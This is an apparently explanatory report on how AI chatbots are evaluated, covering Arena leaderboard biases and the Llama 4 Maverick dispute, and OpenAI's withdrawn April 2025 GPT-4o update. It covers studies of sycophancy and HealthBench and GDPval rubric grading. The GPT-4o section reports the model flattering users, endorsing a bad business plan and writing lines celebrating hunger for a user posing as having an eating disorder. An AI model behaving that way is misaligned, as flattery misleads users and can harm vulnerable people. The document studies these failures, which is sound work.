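The regression can't fully separate the effects of different style features. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The regression also can't fully separate style from substance. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove some of the credit for quality along with the credit for length.

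In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone to the list of features, using a language model to classify the tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. These win rates don't prove that cheerfulness itself wins votes, since better models may also write more cheerful answers.

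### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick that same month as a model anyone could download. Its launch announcement praised the model's performance relative to its cost and credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 (quoted in Willison, 2025), but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version. On 8 April, LMArena publicly criticised Meta over the rating (statement reposted in Willison, 2025).

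LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It released more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could see what voters had seen. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, the experimental version's rank fell.

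LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI News reports. Much of the difference probably came from tuning the experimental version for conversation, although Meta may have changed other things too.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers could not tell from that name that the rating did not apply to the downloadable model.

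### Private testing

Three weeks after the dispute over Maverick's experimental version began, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch. Visitors voted on these variants without learning which company had made them. Developers could see each variant's rating and publish only the one they liked best. The researchers found ten private variants from Google between January and March 2025 and none from academic laboratories.

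Publishing only the best variant's result exaggerates a model's rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating is based on a limited number of votes and so contains random error. With about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 10 points. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54 (see the earlier table of best-of-n selection), so the highest-rated of ten equally good variants scores about 15 points too high on average.

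| Variants tested | Exaggeration with 1,200 votes each | Exaggeration with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

In practice, variants also differ in how much voters like them. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the error is still 10, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 34 points above average. About 28 of those points come from voters' preference for it and about 7 from luck. New votes will gradually remove only the part due to luck. If the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants keeps its 1,200 original votes and collects another 10,800, the exaggeration in its rating falls from 15 points to about 1.5.

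Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of selection and got much larger gains, but their figures conflict. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. If the variants' ratings are normally distributed, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten requires about 65. Both standard deviations are far larger than voting error would produce with 1,200 votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between variants.

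The researchers also tried this on the real site, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is about twice its standard error and may partly reflect a real difference between the versions.

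### Unequal access to data

Developers also learn from the site which questions people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data between January 2024 and March 2025, and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. The operators showed some models more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%.

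This data is useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts sent in December 2024 to models from Cohere, the company where most of the researchers work, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

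| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. The training seems to have taught the model to answer this kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable. The training could still help people who ask similar questions, since a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear.

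The operators also stop showing older models, which can distort the ratings of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically disappeared from the contests, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. The mix of prompts also changed, with English falling from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to little more than half in January 2025, and Russian rising from 1% to about 16%. If a model that was weak in English but strong in Russian were retired early, it would keep a low rating based on the old mix, and earlier wins against it would still count toward its rivals' ratings. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

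### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena rejected several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the 100-point gain did not describe the real site because the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above. (Ties make ratings a little steadier than the table assumes.) LMArena also correctly noted that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals, but a developer who publishes only the higher rating is taking advantage of this kind of random variation.

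LMArena responded to the charge of unequal treatment by saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under rules it had published in March 2024. It had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the contests, giving 40.9% instead. The two figures differ mostly because they define open models differently. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models, whose training materials are also available, at 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

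In the training experiment, a language model judged answers to a fixed set of questions, so LMArena was right that the experiment did not measure votes on its site. Singh and colleagues chose this test because its rankings closely match those from the votes, but a match across existing models doesn't guarantee that training on the site's data would raise a model's rating there as much as its test score.

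The deeper disagreement is about what the votes are for. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the votes express what people want from a chatbot. If the votes are a proxy that also rewards length and cheerfulness, optimising for them will produce more of both, as it apparently did with Maverick. Both parties also had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the following month, according to the *Arena (AI platform)* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

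The operators have since changed some rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who wants to list a model shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the listing until it can test the public version. A model that collected votes before its release keeps a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. The table compares the April 2026 rules with the five changes that Singh and colleagues requested.

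| Requested change | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's rating permanently | Arena shares results for unreleased models privately, and developers can withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such requirement |
| Show models mainly where their ratings are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
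| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena states that it reweights the votes so that showing some models more often does not bias their ratings. Reweighting does not equalise access to data, however, because Arena still gives developers of unreleased models the conversations from their tests, and a developer who tests more variants gets more conversations. The new rules therefore deal well with the Maverick problem and lucky ratings, but developers can still tune many variants to the voters and choose the one with the highest rating.

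### The ranking in 2026

The site renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, according to MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). By June, it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and an annualised run rate of $100 million. It now ranks models separately for several kinds of work, including web search, images and website building.

The leading chatbots have become hard to tell apart. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the general text ranking for 23 to 29 November with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. A model with a 26-point lead wins about 54% of votes against the lower-rated model. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each place, showing the best and worst positions a model could hold given the uncertainty in the ratings.

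A model's rank also depends heavily on the task. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text that week but four in the top ten for building the visible parts of websites. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth for text and outside the top ten for websites. Someone choosing a model to build websites would learn little from the text ranking.

An average can hide similar differences between voters. If half the voters were programmers who chose A over B 80% of the time, and half were novelists who chose B 70% of the time, A would win 55% of all votes and lead by about 35 points, even though most novelists would be better off with B. Arena's public data doesn't identify voters, so researchers can't easily tell such groups apart or find out how many votes came from the same person.

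In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that voters may not notice factual errors, much as hired raters missed them in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, and introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. The method splits answers from a random sample of contests into single claims, keeps those that a web search could reasonably verify, and has AI agents check them. The ranking still depends on human judgment, because Arena chooses how much weight to give facts compared with votes. The same month, Arena began publishing automatic ratings for new models still waiting for human votes.

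These additions make the ranking more informative, but they don't test whether a higher rating means a more useful chatbot. That would require comparing the ratings with something other than votes or checked claims, such as how quickly people finish their work with each model or whether they later find mistakes in that work. The closest evidence is still the small training experiment by Singh and colleagues.

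## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Arena's visitors vote on chatbots from many companies, but companies also collect reactions from their own users. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after using these ratings as a new reward signal in training. People who tried the update before its general release liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

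Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. The mildest form is complimenting the user, but a sycophantic model may also endorse a false belief, give up a correct answer when the user objects, or encourage a bad plan. When one user asked the updated GPT-4o whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger.

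### Training, tests and the decision to launch

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and attributes the problem to an excessive focus on "short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and the decision in more detail.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
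| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI could change it immediately, without retraining the model, so changing it served as a stopgap.

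OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning against several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

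An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, while three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.4 points higher. Adding each new signal moves a quarter of the total weight to it from the primary signal. With one new signal, the candid answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35 points. With two it leads by 0.10, and with all three it trails by 0.15, so training favours flattery. Unlike reward-model over-optimisation, this doesn't require much training, because the flattering answer already has the higher combined score. However, OpenAI has identified only the thumbs data as a new reward signal and has not published any weights.

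Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results "generally looked good", but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of users on the old one. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the product. OpenAI gives no figures, writing only that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that these users were also more likely to come back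 daily.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these impressions because the trial users had responded well. It now says this was "the wrong call".

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could see the replies users posted, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported the complaints and the rollback at the time. Willison (2025) wrote about the changed system prompt before OpenAI explained it. But OpenAI's account of the cause is based on reward signals and test results that it has not released. Researchers also can't rerun the withdrawn model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that the latest fixed, dated copy of GPT-4o OpenAI has provided is from November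 2024.

OpenAI employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same explanation of the cause, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Their account also comes from OpenAI's internal investigation, so it doesn't test the explanation independently.

The reporters' account differs from OpenAI's on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the reporters' sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the updated model did too much to keep conversations going and validate users, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the team did name the problem before launch, management had a much clearer warning than "slightly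 off".

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not want to restore an earlier version and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Flattery was therefore a problem before the thumbs signal of late April, and neither account explains how the March version passed its checks.

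### Whether the testers were right and the numbers wrong

Willison concludes that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. The testers were right about this update, but one case can't show that testers are generally more reliable than measurements.

The A/B tests also recorded human judgement. A thumbs-up is one person's opinion of an answer, and a million of them added together still measure whether users liked the answers. OpenAI had to weigh these quick reactions from many users against the considered impressions of a few experts, who were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

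A thumbs-up also comes too early to measure whether the answer did any good. A user who is told that his soggy cereal cafe has potential may be pleased today and lose his savings in a year. By then, OpenAI may have used his thumbs-up to train several more models. Including more users in the trial would not have helped if they also liked praise.

Daily use takes longer to measure, but it has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A company therefore can't treat rising use as evidence that people are better off. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because unhappy people may use chatbots more.

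The complaints after launch were not a representative sample either, since they came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Most people may have still liked the update, but OpenAI has published no figures on that. The complaints were convincing because anyone could read the posted replies and see what was wrong with them.

The testers' warning, at least as OpenAI describes it, was much harder to act on. A manager couldn't tell from "slightly off" what the model did wrong or how serious it was. If testers had reported that the model praised obviously bad business plans, OpenAI could have tested for that before launch. We know about the warning only because the update failed. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but has not published what testers thought of the others. If testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, nobody had a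 reason to report them.

How useful it is to let testers veto a launch depends on these false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are harmful and testers object to 8 of them. The table shows what happens if they also object to some of the 90 harmless ones.

| Share of harmless updates they object to | Harmless updates blocked | Share of objections that are right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
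| 10% | 9 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 27 | 23% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 45 | 15% | 5.6 |

The last column shows how many times worse a harmful launch must be than blocking a harmless update for the veto to be worthwhile. In the middle row, the rule blocks 27 harmless updates to stop eight harmful ones, so the ratio is 27/8, or about 3.4. When 500 million people use a product every week and some of them ask it about suicide, a harmful launch could easily be that bad. If the worst likely result is an irritating tone, the veto may do more harm than good, especially when the blocked updates would have corrected other faults. A temporary hold would block fewer harmless updates, because testers' doubts would delay the launch while someone looked for a specific fault, and only a confirmed fault would stop it.

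### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI did not give testers an automatic veto. It promised that someone would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a release. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

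- add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models in an earlier "alpha" phase;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help when people find out that advice was bad, but it won't help when they never find out or when they keep enjoying conversations that harm them.

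OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please its users. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained of losing the rapport they had built with the old model, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It gave declining traffic as the reason, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

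### Experiments on flattery

Several experiments have tested whether people prefer flattering answers that serve them worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a chatbot that affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, and others to one that affirmed them less. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The results followed the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 804 people read invented conflicts and a single reply.

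An A/B test based on approval would have picked the sycophantic chatbot in both experiments. The live study gives weaker evidence that this chatbot served people worse, because the researchers couldn't establish who was at fault in a real conflict, and someone who was in the right may have had no reason to apologise. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and didn't follow up on what they did.

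In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

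The largest experiment points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after chatting for up to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

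The ordinary chatbot raised more arguments for the user's side than against it, but it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Flattery that distorts decisions should instead push the two groups further apart. The chatbot also reduced errors on tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers think the useful information in its advice outweighed the flattery. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the groups moved together by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The extra flattery therefore removed most of the benefit, and people rated that chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

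Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people apart. Expert intuition about sycophancy was badly wrong here, though OpenAI's testers had been right a year earlier. But the decisions were mostly impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or pride is involved.

These results fit together if people dislike a chatbot that resists them but gain little from extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found this pattern when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed only in their instructions. People rated their satisfaction with the "objective" version, which put accuracy before agreement, at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. Making the standard version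 more sycophantic did not significantly improve its rating. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbots' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. The policy discussions do not show that disagreement itself lowered the objective version's rating, because the instructions may also have made it sound colder.

If extra flattery raises approval so little, it may not explain why the trial users liked the April update. An A/B test compares whole versions, and the update differed from its predecessor in several other ways.

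Asking people directly whether a chatbot is sycophantic might help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) did this, and the average ratings of highly and mildly sycophantic chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed one of a mildly sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. But people don't necessarily notice sycophancy unprompted. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on technical problems mostly failed to spot the difference between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. One of them ignored a correct warning and then rated the chatbot as unreliable because of that warning.

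### Tests for sycophancy in current models

Researchers can also test models without asking users for ratings. Naveed and Fain used several published tests on their four versions, and some of these appear below. In the second column, a simulated user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer. In the last, the model is given each side of the same dispute in turn and may tell both people that they are right.

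| Version | Accuracy on neutral questions | Accuracy after repeated objections | Accepts the user's assumptions | Supports both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Standard | 54.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The first two columns use different questions, so scores can be compared only within each column. All four versions do about equally well on neutral questions. A company that tested only knowledge would not notice any difference between them, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations failed to detect the problem in April 2025.

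One sycophancy test can't replace the others either. When a user said "I really like" a poem or an argument, the standard version gave more positive feedback than before in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 90.4%, although it was far worse at defending correct answers.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gives over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The company has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts on an evaluation of how its models respond to people in distress, which includes everyday relationship problems. Tom's Hardware also reports an outside test by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, in which the newer GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from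 their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it.

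## Expert rubrics and model judges

OpenAI's testers could say only that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, which gave managers little to act on. Experts have to be more specific when they write a rubric, because they must state in advance what a good answer should contain, what it should avoid and how much each point matters. A language model can then check any number of answers against the rubric, so the experts' work can be reused, like the reference translations that BLEU needs.

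In 2025, OpenAI released two benchmarks meant to make expert judgement cheaper. In HealthBench, physicians write rubrics and a model applies them. In GDPval, professionals compare finished work without being told who made it, and OpenAI uses a model to predict their choices.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. A grading model, normally GPT-4.1, takes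 one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it, with no partial credit. If wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the answer's score is

Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive wⱼ).

A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

In an invented example, a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old with a fever.

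| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that the child needs urgent care | 8 | met | met |
| Asks whether the child is drinking | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains that the dose of paracetamol depends on weight | 4 | met | met |
| Uses plain language | 3 | met | met |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −6 | not met | met |
| Score | | 15/20 = 75% | 14/20 = 70% |

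Anyone who accepts these verdicts will calculate the same scores, but most of the result depends on people's opinions about which criteria to include, how many points each is worth, and how to interpret borderline answers. No criterion covers harmful herbal remedies, so an answer that also recommended one would lose no points. If the aspirin penalty were 4 points instead of 6, answer B would score 80% and win. If answer A mentions trouble breathing but not unusual drowsiness, a strict grader might decide that it hasn't listed the warning signs, and its score would fall from 75% to 35%.

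### Physicians' agreement with each other and with the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each combination. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases.

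OpenAI's main figure for the grader is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for each label is 2a/(2a + b), where a is the number of cases in which grader and physician both chose that label, and b is the number in which only one did. Physicians marked 77% of the combinations as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. But its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reported 0.707 from an independent repeat on 3,000 combinations.

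These verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that OpenAI reuses across conversations. Physicians wrote most of the other criteria, each for a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-generated search summaries, and 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. OpenAI's large validation therefore doesn't directly test most of the grader's judgments.

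Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would not have made the verdicts much more consistent. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, and removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the rate of split verdicts by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, but part of this pattern is automatic because the same verdicts determined which answers counted as borderline. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of its variance.

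Experts agree much more about whether a criterion is suitable than about whether an answer meets it. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians reviewed rubrics adapted for Japan. They agreed on 93.7% of the criteria when judging the wording, but on 75.6% when judging whether an answer met them (a kappa of 0.51). Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which covers finance and law, shows a similar difference, with 93.9% agreement on the criteria and 79.6% agreement between two experts who applied them. Agreement on the criteria may be higher partly because people tend to approve text that someone else has finished.

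Scale AI's model judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. That makes the judge comparable to one expert but not to a panel. If every verdict has a right answer and experts err independently, each expert is right about 88% of the time, the judge about 89%, and a majority of three experts about 96%. Running the same judge three times would help much less, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

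Rubrics seem to make model judges better. In a study of about 50 cases reported in *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a model that followed a rubric had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that judged without the rubric method.

### Length, local medicine and HealthBench scores in 2026

Because most criteria reward an answer for including something, a longer answer has more chances to earn points. HealthBench Professional, a successor that OpenAI released in 2026 for clinicians' questions, therefore comes with a correction for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula. If s is the original score as a fraction and ℓ is the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

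s − c(ℓ − 2000).

The constant c deducts 2.94 percentage points from an answer's score per 1,000 extra characters on HealthBench Professional and 7.84 points on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original benchmark. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model, applied this penalty to two leading general models with extended reasoning switched off.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
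| HealthBench Hard, original | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted | 32.0 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench Professional, original | 67.9 | 62.4 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted | 57.8 | 59.1 |

The length adjustment reverses the order on HealthBench Professional. Based on the scores, Opus 5's answers averaged about 5,500 characters, compared with 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 would still lead if the penalty were below about 2.4 points per 1,000 characters. A reader who wants thorough answers might prefer a smaller penalty than a busy clinician would, so which model ranks first depends partly on a constant that medical facts don't determine.

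Rubrics also contain assumptions about the health system they were written for. Hisada and colleagues compared HealthBench rubrics that a model had translated into Japanese with versions that physicians had adapted. A translated rubric might reward an answer for giving a foreign emergency number, or penalise advice that was correct for the Japanese version of a medicine. Among criteria that the physicians had changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, though some of that was noise, since repeated grading alone flipped 7.3%. As in image recognition, the ranking of models stayed similar even though the individual scores were unreliable. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings of 18 models was 0.817, which means about 91% of pairs kept the same order if there were no ties.

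Average scores can also hide occasional bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's later claim that GPT-5.4 outperforms physicians on HealthBench Professional, even when the physicians have unlimited time and web access. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results it had published for GPT-6 Astra.

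### GDPval and the cost of expert comparison

A rubric suits questions for which experts can list the important points in advance. That is harder for a slide deck or a property brochure, where appearance and structure matter too. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare whole pieces of work instead. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the benchmark's 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, each with any files the job requires and a finished version by a human professional.

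Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the model's work against the professional's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A single win rate combines these qualities, weighted by how much each expert valued them.

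A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. OpenAI asked new experts to rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and catastrophic in about 3%. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's version was better after all. In most of the rest, they found it usable but weaker than the professional's.

The professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per public task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if a professional tried GPT-5 once, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever the model's version was not better, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. The calculation doesn't account for the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

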